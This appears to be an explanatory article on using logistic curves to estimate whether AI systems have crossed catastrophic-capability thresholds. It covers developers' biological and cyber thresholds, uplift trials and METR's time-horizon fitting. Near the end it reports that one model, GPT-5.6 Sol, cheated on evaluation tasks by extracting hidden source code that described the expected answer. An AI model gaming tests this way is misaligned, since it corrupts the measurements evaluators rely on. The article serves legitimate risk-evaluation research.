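# Logistic threshold models for estimating the probability of catastrophic AI capabilities

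## What the logistic curve says about an uncertain threshold

A logistic threshold model uses an S-shaped curve to convert a measure of an AI system's capability into a probability that the system can already do something dangerous. The horizontal axis shows the capability measure, which may be a benchmark score, an index value or the length of task that a system can finish. The critical threshold is the level of capability at which a stated kind of serious harm becomes feasible, such as when an AI system can give an untrained person enough help to make a biological weapon. Nobody knows exactly where this threshold is. The height of the curve at a given score is the crossing probability, meaning the probability that the score is at or above the critical threshold.

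There is no single standard method called a logistic threshold model. Toxicologists have fitted the logistic curve to lethal doses since the 1940s, test theorists apply it to exam questions, and people who evaluate AI systems now apply it to tasks. A model of catastrophic capabilities borrows from all three. They use the same formula but give it different meanings, so how to read a result depends a good deal on which meaning the modeller has in mind.

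### Midpoint, slope and log-odds

The curve has two parameters:

P(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(x − m)))

Here x is the capability level and P(x) is the crossing probability. The midpoint m is the capability level at which this probability is 50%, because the exponent is zero when x = m. The slope k sets how quickly the probability rises around m. Cramer (2003), in *The origins and development of the logit model*, writes the same function as exp(Z)/(1 + exp(Z)) with Z = α + βX, which is equivalent when β = k and α = −km.

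The S-shape is awkward to reason about, so it helps to straighten it. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. For the logistic curve they come to

ln(P / (1 − P)) = k(x − m)

which is a straight line in x. Every extra unit of capability adds k to the log-odds, or, what amounts to the same thing, multiplies the odds by exp(k).

| Log-odds | Odds, crossed to not crossed | Crossing probability |
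|---|---|---|
| −6 | 1 to 403 | 0.25% |
| −4 | 1 to 55 | 1.8% |
| −2 | 1 to 7.4 | 11.9% |
| −1 | 1 to 2.7 | 26.9% |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73.1% |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88.1% |
| 4 | 55 to 1 | 98.2% |

Equal steps in log-odds produce very unequal changes in probability. Going from −6 to −4 adds about one and a half percentage points, while going from −2 to 0 adds 38. But the first step is larger in relative terms, multiplying the probability by about seven, compared with about four for the second. Far below the midpoint, the curve is nearly exponential, P(x) ≈ exp(k(x − m)). The model therefore predicts a long run of tiny probabilities before the probability becomes large.

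The curve is steepest at the midpoint, where one more unit of capability adds roughly k/4 to the probability (for small k). The probability rises from 10% to 90% over about 4.4/k units of capability.

### Deriving the curve from an unknown threshold

Suppose the harm becomes feasible at a single level T and stays feasible above it. If T were known, the graph of crossing probability would be a step, with a value of 0 below T and 1 at T and above. The curve is smooth only because T is unknown.

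Let a modeller's belief about T take the form of a logistic distribution, a symmetrical bell with density

f(t) = k exp(−k(t − m)) / (1 + exp(−k(t − m)))²

A system at level x has crossed the threshold exactly when T ≤ x. The crossing probability is then the area under the bell to the left of x, and integrating f from minus infinity up to x gives

P(T ≤ x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(x − m)))

This is exactly the earlier two-parameter formula. The midpoint is both the mean and the median of the belief about the threshold. The standard deviation is π/(k√3), or about 1.8/k, so a steeper curve (larger k) represents a more confident belief.

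In this derivation, the slope parameter k measures how precisely people know the threshold, not how abruptly the danger sets in. The curve can be very gentle even if the danger appears suddenly at a threshold nobody can locate precisely.

The argument also works with other bell-shaped distributions for the threshold. A normal distribution, for example, produces a different S-curve, called the probit. Cramer notes that the two curves can be made to resemble each other closely for probabilities between 0.3 and 0.7. They differ more in the tails, where estimates of catastrophic risk often fall.

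### One threshold, many thresholds, or a noisy measurement

Assuming a single hidden threshold is only one way to derive the formula. The standard example of such a threshold comes from climate economics. Lemoine and Traeger (2012), in *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change*, model a policymaker who does not know the temperature at which the climate system shifts irreversibly, through melted ice sheets or large releases of methane. There is one planet with one threshold, and the probability describes the policymaker's ignorance of where that threshold lies.

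Bioassay measures a substance's potency by its effect on a group of living things. *Methods of Estimating the LD50 in Quantal Response Data* describes the usual experiment, in which animals are divided at random into groups, each group gets a different dose, and the experimenter counts how many respond. The curve-fitting methods assume that every animal has an individual tolerance, a dose below which it does not respond and above which it does. The curve's midpoint is then the median tolerance, which toxicologists call the LD50, and its height at a given dose is the share of animals that the dose kills. *A comparison of tolerance distributions in bioassay* gives the inanimate example of explosives, each with its own height above which it detonates when dropped. The AI counterpart is a population of would-be attackers, among whom a trained microbiologist needs much less help than a novice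 does. It could also be a set of tasks of differing difficulty.

Measurement noise can also produce the curve, even when everybody agrees where the threshold is. Cramer recounts that astronomers who relied on human observers found that the readings varied for no apparent reason, and that the German scholar Gustav Fechner later studied such variation by asking people to tell weights apart. Benchmark scores are similarly noisy. A score may be too high if the questions were familiar to the system, or too low if the testers prompted it badly. If the errors follow a logistic distribution, and the testers know nothing else about the system, the two-parameter formula again gives the probability that its real capability exceeds a known threshold, with m at the threshold.

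These readings give the same probabilities until somebody reaches a given level and nothing happens. A hypothetical curve with a midpoint of 50 points and a slope of 0.1 per point assigns 50% to a score of 50 and 73% to a score of 60. An actor then makes a serious attempt at the harm with a system that scores 50, and fails. We assume for now that the attempt would have succeeded if the system had been over the threshold. The table gives the crossing probability in the next case, with the midpoint and slope held fixed.

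| What the curve describes | Same system, new actor | New system also scoring 50, same actor | New system scoring 60, new actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unknown threshold | 0% | 0% | 46% |
| A different threshold for each actor | 50% | 0% | 73% |
| Noise in the score | 0% | 50% | 73% |

With one unknown threshold, the failure rules out every value of T up to 50, so the chance that T is no higher than 60 becomes (0.731 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 46%. Liski and Salanié (2019), in *Tipping points, delays, and the control of catastrophes*, describe this as truncating beliefs from below, so that the past matters only through the highest level anyone has tried. The policymaker in Lemoine and Traeger similarly learns that temperatures already reached are free of tipping points. Because the result applies to everyone, this is the most reassuring of the three assumptions after a period without a catastrophe,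 and the one that most needs to be justified.

If each actor has a different threshold, one actor's failure at a score of 50 doesn't change the next actor's even chance of succeeding. Only a run of failures is evidence about the population as a whole. If the curve were right, ten independent actors would all fail at a score of 50 about once in a thousand times, so ten failures in a row would be strong grounds for revising the curve by moving its midpoint up, rather than truncating it.

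With a noisy score, the failure shows that the score of 50 overstated this system's capability. The estimate for another system with the same score is still 50%. Better testing would bring this curve closer to a step, but it would not make a population of attackers more alike. A crossing probability for a real AI system will usually combine all three sources of uncertainty, and a modeller who does not separate them has no principled way to update it after an uneventful year.

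### From population growth to doses and exams

The same function has a fourth use, which is to describe growth over time. The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst devised it to model populations, in a short note of 1838 and a fuller paper of 1845 that gave the curve its name. He made growth proportional both to the current population and to the room left below a ceiling. If P is the population as a share of that ceiling, then dP/dt = βP(1 − P), and the solution is a logistic curve in t. Here a height of 0.8 means that the population has reached 80% of its final size, not that an event has an 80% chance of happening.

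Verhulst's population forecasts set the ceiling too low. He made the curve pass through three observations, which gave limits of 6.6 million people for Belgium and 40 million for France. When Cramer wrote, the two countries had 10.2 and 58.7 million. Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed rediscovered the function in 1920 and fitted it well to American censuses from 1790 to 1910, but their ceiling of 197 million also proved far too low. Benchmark scores that rise and level off over the years follow the same kind of growth curve, and the height of that curve is not the probability of crossing a threshold.

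The probabilistic use developed separately, in toxicology. In the early 1930s the pharmacologist John Gaddum and the entomologist Chester Bliss set out a standard dose-response model in which tolerances are normally distributed, usually on a logarithmic scale of dose. Bliss coined the word "probit", for probability unit. Joseph Berkson, a physician and statistician who had worked with Reed on self-accelerating chemical reactions, then applied the growth curve to dose-response data. Berkson (1944), in *Application of the logistic function to bio-assay*, fitted it to death rates at different drug concentrations and reported a somewhat better fit than the normal curve gave in seven examples from the literature.

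That evidence was weak. Armitage and Allen pointed out that Berkson had fitted the logistic by minimising chi-squared, a measure of misfit, and the normal curve by maximum likelihood, then compared the two on chi-squared. Their own comparison on twelve data sets did not support his conclusion. Other critics objected that the logistic was not based on a recognised distribution of tolerances. This objection matters little for AI thresholds, because nobody has grounds for assuming a normal distribution there either. David Finney, who wrote the standard textbook on probits, also eventually conceded that the tolerance distribution was merely a substructure and that what mattered was how the probability depends on dose.

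Berkson's curve prevailed largely because its log-odds have a one-line formula, were easy to calculate by hand, and proved useful to statisticians well outside toxicology. In Cramer's count of articles in the major statistical journals, "logit", Berkson's word for the log-odds, overtook "probit" in the early 1970s. In 1990–94, "logit" appeared in 311 articles and "probit" in 127.

Georg Rasch, a Danish mathematician, established the logistic curve in test theory. In his model, the chance that a person answers a question correctly depends on the person's ability minus the question's difficulty, so each question has its own midpoint on the ability scale. The term "logit" reflects the curve's separate origins in different fields. According to *Why logistic (sigmoid) ogive and not autocatalytic curve?*, Berkson derived the term from "logistic unit", Rasch from "logistic transform" and the test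 theorist Ben Wright from "log-odds unit". AI benchmarks are collections of questions and tasks, so the curve's use in test theory matters most for measuring capability.

### Crossing a threshold is not a catastrophe

Crossing a threshold makes a harm feasible, but the catastrophe itself may happen much later or never. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) represents the two separately. In its model, a crossing occurs when a random parameter of an AI system exceeds a fixed critical value. The system's safe equilibrium then disappears or loses stability, and the system jumps to another state. Another variable represents the expected catastrophic impact.

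Liski and Salanié illustrate the delay between crossing a threshold and the resulting damage with a skater on ice that gets thinner away from the shore. The first crack marks the crossing. The skater can still turn back while the ice holds, and the damage when it breaks depends on how far the skater is from shore. The delay is longer in their ecological example, where breaking up a habitat may commit species to extinction decades or centuries later.

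Because a catastrophe can come some time after the threshold is crossed, the absence of one so far doesn't prove that the threshold is still ahead. In the model, the catastrophe follows the crossing after a random wait, arriving at a constant rate α. Suppose capability has jumped from far below to a level x, and s years have passed without a catastrophe. Bayes' rule then gives log-odds of k(x − m) − αs that the threshold has been crossed. On the invented curve, at a score of 50 and with an average wait of two years, one quiet year lowers the probability of a crossing from 50% to 38%, and five quiet years lower it to 8%. If the average wait is twenty years, five quiet years lower it only to 44%.

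Even this assumes that every crossing eventually ends in disaster. With a dangerous AI capability, somebody also has to attempt the harm, obtain whatever else it requires and get past the defences. A crossing probability also differs from a yearly rate. Liski and Salanié contrast the unknown threshold with models that treat a system under pressure like a machine, whose chance of breaking down in the next period depends only on its present state. A 5% chance of breakdown each year compounds to about 40% over ten years, whereas a 5% chance that a system has already crossed a fixed threshold stays at 5% unless its capability changes or people learn more about the threshold.

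## Defining the threshold and choosing a measure of capability

The probability that an AI system will cross a capability threshold is useful only if people could later agree on whether it had. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends thresholds specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict on a model. To meet that standard, a threshold has to state whom the AI system helps, what task it helps them with, how much it increases their chance of completing the task, and what they would have used without it. Evaluators call this increase "uplift".

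### What the developers' wording leaves open

The largest AI developers publish capability thresholds and commit to stronger safeguards when a model reaches one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels. A High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability could open unprecedented new ones. Anthropic's levels for chemical and biological weapons are CB-1 and CB-2. Its earlier policies called the corresponding levels CBRN-3 and CBRN-4, which also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. The table condenses the current definitions for biology and chemistry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's definitions, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's.

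| Level | Who receives help | To do what | How much help | Compared with what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | "Meaningful" | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole production cycle | Enough to "enable" it | No baseline in the wording |
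| Anthropic CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds | Make or obtain, and deploy, weapons with catastrophic potential | "Significantly help" | No baseline in the wording |
| Anthropic CB-2 | Threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | The same, with damage far beyond that of COVID-19 | "Significantly help" | No baseline in the wording |

None of the four definitions quantifies the help. OpenAI's High level comes closest to being testable, but ailabwatch objects in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that it could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. These readings can imply very different capability scores. If novices' individual thresholds follow a logistic curve with a slope of 0.1 per point, as on the hypothetical curve used earlier, a model that enables 0.01% of novices scores 92 points lower than one that enables half.

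A strength of OpenAI's wording is that its 2021 baseline is fixed. When models are compared with the tools the public has now, each new free model raises the threshold. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, rates the open model Beam as a "Limited" biological risk partly because Beam did not materially expand the threat compared with similar open models. Under that test, models can become steadily more dangerous as a group without any one of them crossing the threshold.

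A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level when it meets either of two conditions. The crossing probability is therefore at least as high as the higher of the two conditions' separate probabilities, and a modeller who estimates only one of them will set the curve too low. Google DeepMind's biological threshold refers to additional expected harm at severe scale, which depends on how many people attempt an attack as well as on what the model can do, so a capability score alone is not enough to determine whether a model has crossed it.

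Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic says in its April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it is hard to be confident whether a model passes CB-1. Anthropic also concedes in the card that CB-2, read literally, already describes many existing models, but it considers that reading a poor match for the risks it has in mind and expects to revise the text. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's framework is changing too. An estimate should therefore specify which version of the threshold it refers to.

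Choosing numbers can turn a vaguely worded threshold into a test, as Anterola and colleagues do for the risk that AI systems accelerate AI research. OpenAI's Critical level in this area includes achieving a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anterola and colleagues' rule requires a developer's models to improve at least five times faster than a fixed past trend for at least three months. They measure improvement on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for each model that Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks.

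Claude Mythos Preview scored 161 on Anthropic's own version of the index, up from 145 for a model released 134 days earlier. That is a rate of 43.6 points a year, or 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16.4, so Mythos did not cross the threshold. The researchers extracted the scores imprecisely from a PDF, so other evaluators may dispute the inputs, but they can all apply the same rule.

### What "cannot rule out" asserts

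Developers often report a threshold decision without claiming that the model has crossed the threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a coming model, Astra. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold. On 1 September, after further evaluations, *Path to Astra* reported that OpenAI believed Astra met it.

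"Cannot rule out" describes the state of the evidence. If a developer considers a capability ruled out once the crossing probability falls below 1%, then "cannot rule out" means only that the probability is at least 1%, so it could be 2% or 90%. On a logistic curve, the model could be anywhere above a point 4.6/k units below the midpoint. Developers do not publish the cutoff they use, so even this lower bound is unknown.

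The phrase can also become true without any gain in dangerous capability. Developers usually rule out a capability by showing that the model fails a test. Once models pass nearly all of the available tests, developers can no longer do this, even if the tests were easier than causing the harm.

Many decisions in biology are precautionary in this way. According to Anterola and colleagues, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High while saying it lacked definitive evidence, and Anthropic provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed CB-1. A modeller who enters these decisions as observed crossings will put the midpoint too low. These decisions are better treated as weak lower bounds on a probability.

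### Candidates for the horizontal axis

Anterola and colleagues judge measures by three criteria from earlier work by Murray and colleagues: scores should still have room to rise, outside researchers should have validated the measure, and it should be relevant to the risk in question. For a logistic model, scores must also be comparable across AI models and years, and a higher score must not mean a less dangerous system.

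Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, has no upper limit, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. But compute is an input, and the capability it produces changes as algorithms improve. An illustration in Anthropic's policy includes a threefold increase in algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency grew that much every year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall ninefold in two years, and a threshold expressed in compute would soon be out of date. Compute also isn't specific to biological or any other kind of harm.

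OpenAI has proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other evaluations to set industry-wide limits, as Anews reported in *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Perplexity is closer to a measure of the finished model. However, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's published values, because they come from its internal code.

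A general index such as the ECI stays useful for longer than any single benchmark because it works as long as some of its tests remain difficult. It suits a threshold that depends on broad ability, such as automating research, but it may rank models wrongly for a specialised harm. A developer could remove dangerous biology from the training data with little effect on the index, and a narrow biological design tool could be dangerous without registering on it. Scores also depend on which benchmarks the index includes. Anthropic uses a different selection from Epoch, so its figure of 161 is not on Epoch's scale.

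A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate. It is useful because people can compare it with the work an attack would require. The evaluation organisation METR, which produces the best-known series of time-horizon estimates, uses mostly software tasks, so applying its results to laboratory work requires a large assumption. Anterola and colleagues also noted that by May 2026 METR's suite contained only a few tasks that leading models could not complete. For a model that completes almost all the tasks, the measurement gives only a lower bound on x.

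### The Virology Capabilities Test

Benchmarks in the relevant field are more specific. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), for example, tests practical troubleshooting of virology experiments. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, leaving out explicitly hazardous material. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) attributes the suite that includes the VCT to SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the Center for AI Safety.

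The July 2026 version has 279 questions, of which 107 need no images. Each question presents four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only for selecting every correct statement and no incorrect ones. A model guessing at random would get a four-statement question right about once in 16 tries, and a ten-statement question about once in 1,024.

Experts scored 21.1% on the text-only questions. When Reflection tested 13 open models on these questions for the *Beam Model Technical Report*, GLM-5.2 scored highest at 56.4%, followed by Inkling 1T at 55.5%, then Beam and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 52% each. For closed models, Anterola and colleagues report approximate scores of 30% for GPT-4o, 35% for Claude Opus 4, 41% for GPT-5 and 52% for GPT-5.5. The closed-model scores predate the July version, so small differences between the two sets mean little.

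Small differences within Reflection's own results also mean little, because with 107 questions and a score near 50%, the choice of questions alone gives a standard error of nearly five percentage points. Rankings change from one biology test to another. Beam came first on a test of knowledge about human pathogens and eighth on one of general molecular biology. Kimi K3 led the general test but scored below Beam on the VCT. A modeller who switched between these tests would order the models differently along the horizontal axis and so get a different curve. The scoring also counts a refusal as a wrong answer, so a model that refuses often may look less capable than it is.

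Models can still score higher on the VCT, but the test is no longer useful as a warning that they are approaching expert level, because they passed that level some time ago. Anterola and colleagues therefore treat expert-level performance on it as a precondition for their proposed threshold rather than a trigger. The test cannot show how high a model must score before a novice using it would start to succeed in a laboratory.

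### A laboratory trial with a null result

An uplift trial examines that question directly by comparing people given access to a model with people who are not. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus leading language models. The participants had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together stood in for a dual-use workflow. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, and the staff who assessed the results did not know who had used a model.

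The main outcome was completion of a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with models completed it (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). Success rates were higher with models on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant in the full group. A later, unplanned analysis pooled the tasks and estimated that models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42. The 95% credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, and the probability of any benefit was 85.5%.

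The trial was too small to rule out that the models helped. Its planners had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish the core sequence, but so few did that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the standard formula, detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with 80% power would take about 320 people in each group, four times as many as took part. Participants with models also got further on average, with higher completion at 21 of the 22 tracked stages.

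Participants had access to Claude Opus 4 from the start and to GPT-5 from August 2025, and both models score well above the experts on the VCT. But experts wrote the VCT's questions in technical language, whereas novices have to work out what to ask and notice when an answer is wrong. Models often gave incorrect answers on one of the core tasks. The tasks also required some physical skill, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

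Good advice also adds less at steps that people would probably complete without it. Anterola and colleagues model an attack as a series of steps and multiply the chances of success at each. If a novice would already get through the planning step 80% of the time, perfect help with planning can multiply the overall chance of success by at most 1.25. Larger gains have to come from the steps where people usually fail. Scores on a test of planning knowledge can therefore keep rising long after they have stopped predicting uplift.

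The choice of task makes a large difference even among uplift studies. A table in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) lists a study by Arora and colleagues of 57 novices, in which models multiplied accuracy on computer-based biology tasks by 4.16. It also lists an Anthropic trial with an uplift of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4, while Anterola and colleagues cite 1.82 for the same model on protocol scores. Anthropic used a cut-off of 2, so the model would exceed it with an uplift of 2.53 but not with 1.82.

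Trials are too slow and expensive to serve as the horizontal axis. By the time Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, developers had released several newer models, and they warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate for frontier models. Trials are more useful for locating the threshold on a cheaper scale. This one is evidence that models scoring around 35% to 41% on the VCT did not produce large uplift among novices in eight weeks. It is much weaker evidence about models scoring 55%.

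### The Threshold Exceedance Framework

Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, try to turn the usual threshold wording into a fixed procedure. Their framework, released in July 2026, sets criteria for the participants, the threats and the effect of the model. For biology, a participant must have passed at least one relevant college course but not completed a degree in the field. Each scenario must involve an attempt to cause at least 100 casualties. The framework compares the model's effect with that of public tools such as a search engine.

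To provide material uplift, the model must improve expert grades by a statistically significant amount and by at least 10% of the range of the grading scale. It must do so both when people write a plan from scratch with the model and when they use it to revise an existing plan. Three further criteria cover expert-level instruction, practical guidance and the likelihood that a plan would succeed.

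The researchers applied these criteria to an unnamed pre-release model. They obtained usable results from 527 participants or teams across four kinds of weapon, and 67 experts graded the written plans without knowing which involved the model. Nobody carried out a plan. Each likelihood in the table is the lower of two averages, one from the technical experts and one from the operational experts, with its cut-off in brackets.

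| Domain | Plans with expert-level instruction (10%) | Likelihood of delivery | Likelihood of mass casualties | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% (55%) | 11% (3%) | No |
| Biological | 19% | 7% (26%) | 2.6% (4%) | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% (7%) | 21% (2%) | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 8% (17%) | Not assessed | No |

The model exceeded the cut-off for expert-level instruction in every domain, but produced material uplift only in the radiological one. The laboratory trial showed the same gap between good answers and improved performance.

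The researchers consulted subject experts before choosing cut-offs of 10% for expert-level instruction and 70% for the share of plans with practical guidance, but they took the likelihood cut-offs from records of past plots. Of 89 biological plots in which someone apparently intended to release an agent, 23 led to its use, which gives a cut-off of 26%. The radiological cut-off of 7% comes from three cases out of 42.

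No recorded biological plot caused 100 casualties, so the researchers set the mass-casualty cut-off at 4%, based on the four plots that caused ten or more. The model's 2.6% would have exceeded the cut-off if they had used the actual count of zero. The model's figure would also have exceeded 4% if they had averaged the two panels' estimates instead of taking the lower one, because the operational experts put the likelihood at 19.6%. Neither change would have altered the overall verdict for biology, which also failed on delivery and material uplift, but both show how much a yes-or-no result can depend on the decision rule.

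A cut-off based on the range of a scale, unlike one based on a ratio, also requires a larger relative increase when the baseline is lower. On a probability scale, 10% of the range is ten percentage points. To add ten points to the 6.6% success rate of the internet group in the laboratory trial, a model would have to multiply that rate by 2.5. It would have to multiply a 1% success rate by 11, whereas a doubling would satisfy Anthropic's cut-off.

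A threshold also needs to specify whether it applies to the model with or without its safeguards. After the radiological result, the developer added training data and content filters aimed at the problem, and the model no longer exceeded the criteria when retested. Its general capability score might hardly have changed, so the same score can fall on either side of the threshold.

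## Fitting the curve to test results

With enough recorded passes and failures, a modeller can estimate a curve's midpoint and slope, usually by logistic regression, which finds the values that make those results most probable. This works reasonably well for measuring how capable an AI system is, but it can't locate a catastrophic threshold that no system is known to have crossed.

### Logistic regression on passes and failures

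In an invented example, an AI system attempts tasks of five different lengths, making ten attempts at each length. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to finish it.

| Task length | Passes out of 10 | Fitted chance of a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 9 | 92% |
| 30 minutes | 8 | 77% |
| 1 hour | 5 | 50% |
| 2 hours | 2 | 23% |
| 4 hours | 1 | 8% |

Let d be the task's length counted in doublings from one hour, so that d is −2 for 15 minutes and 2 for four hours. If p is the chance of a pass, the model is

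ln(p / (1 − p)) = k(m − d)

The sign is reversed from the earlier formula because the horizontal axis now shows task difficulty, and success is less likely on harder tasks.

For any trial values of m and k, the formula gives p for every attempt. The probability of the recorded result is then p if the attempt was a pass and 1 − p if it was a failure. Assuming the attempts are independent, multiplying these probabilities together gives the probability of the whole record, which is called the likelihood. Software works with its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

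ℓ(m, k) = Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

Here y is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The software starts from a guess and adjusts m and k until no small change raises ℓ. The fitted curve then predicts 25 passes in total, the same number as in the record, and the average d of those passes also matches the record. The fitted midpoint is one hour, as the symmetry of the data suggests, and the fitted slope is 1.20 log-odds per doubling.

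The confidence interval is narrower when ℓ falls more sharply from its peak. Each attempt adds information about the curve's position in proportion to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an even chance and about 0.01 for a 99% chance. Twenty-five attempts at a task with a 99% chance of success therefore provide about as much information as one attempt at a task with an even chance. In the example, the approximate 95% intervals are 40 to 91 minutes for the midpoint and 0.57 to 1.83 for the slope. The upper end of the slope's interval is more than three times the lower end, so predictions far from the midpoint are much less certain than the midpoint.

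This curve measures one system's ability, and its midpoint could serve as x, the capability level that goes into a threshold model. Estimating the probability that x is high enough for a catastrophe requires a separate curve.

### METR's time horizon

METR's best-known measurements use this method. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed measuring the time horizon at a 50% success rate. A task's length is defined by how long skilled people take to complete it, and the AI system usually finishes several times faster.

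METR's Time Horizon 1.1, introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR measures the length of a task. METR times software engineers on the task, typically over about four attempts, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no valid human time, often because too few people succeeded, so it uses an expert's estimate.

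Each AI model then attempts each task several times, typically eight. In a March 2026 review of its own modelling, METR (2026) gives the curve it fits to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

The task's length is t, and the software estimates a horizon h and a slope β for each AI model. A family of n tasks gets a weight of 1/√n per task, which stops large families from dominating. Solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any success rate:

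t = h((1 − P)/P)^(1/β)

At 50% this is simply h, and at 80% it is h multiplied by (1/4)^(1/β).

METR computes confidence intervals with a bootstrap. It resamples task families, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and refits the curve to each new sample. The spread of the refitted horizons gives the interval. Resampling whole families matters because a different choice of tasks could have produced a very different horizon. For recent models, the interval often runs from half the estimated horizon to double it.

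Repeated attempts at one task provide less information than the same number of attempts at different tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian find that an AI model's attempts at a task all have the same outcome 83% of the time, whereas a fit that assumes independence predicts about 60%. One of the alternative models in METR's review allows a correlation of 0.1 between attempts, at which eight attempts provide about as much information as 4.7 independent ones.

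### What the March 2026 review changed

Until 3 March 2026, METR's software also subtracted a penalty for steep slopes, a technique called regularisation. The penalty was a mistake and made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing it reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected older models less. METR then tested how much other choices would change the results, concentrating on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time.

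| Data or method | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected fit | 11 h 59 min |
| Every attempt at a task under 15 minutes counted as a success | about 9 h |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 5 h 20 min |

The second row has a shorter 50% horizon even though its results are better. AI models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and a logistic curve with a normal slope gives such failures almost no probability. They therefore reduce the likelihood severely, and the software flattens the whole curve to fit them. A flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. When METR removed the failures on short tasks, the curve became steeper, the 50% horizon fell by a quarter, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours.

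Errors in task lengths have a similar effect. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The longest measured lengths are likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR estimated the size of this effect by adding more noise, observing how the horizon changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This method is rough, and METR says the correction could be anywhere from 0% to 60%.

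The private-task result depends on very few tasks. Opus 4.6 did especially well on five public tasks from one collection, RE-Bench, and removing the public tasks cut its horizon by 40%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. Even if that rules out leakage, a few tasks can evidently move the estimate by several hours.

METR also compared the fits by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all AI models predicted best, apparently because estimating separate slopes added more noise than information. When the slope is shared, METR's equation is a version of Rasch's model from test theory, with AI models in place of students.

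Nguyen and Fithian confirmed the advantage of a shared slope on 26 AI models, then relaxed METR's assumption that every doubling of task length adds the same difficulty for an AI model. The curve they fitted is close to linear except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat, so a 30-minute task is hardly harder than a 2-minute one. An increase in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore represents much less progress than one from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold. A threshold model with the time horizon on its horizontal axis would treat the two increases as equal.

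The results also depend on what counts as a pass. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR concluded that the horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating attempts. Bootstrap confidence intervals don't cover that uncertainty, because the bootstrap takes the scores as given.

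### Why values above 16 hours are unreliable

Locating a midpoint requires tasks on both sides of it. Time Horizon 1.1 contains no task longer than 30 hours. When METR (2026) introduced it, 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. For a model with a horizon of 16 hours, few tasks are longer than the midpoint, and most of their lengths are estimates. The position of the curve then depends largely on its assumed shape and on how the model did on shorter tasks.

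METR added its warning about values above 16 hours in May 2026, when it published a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

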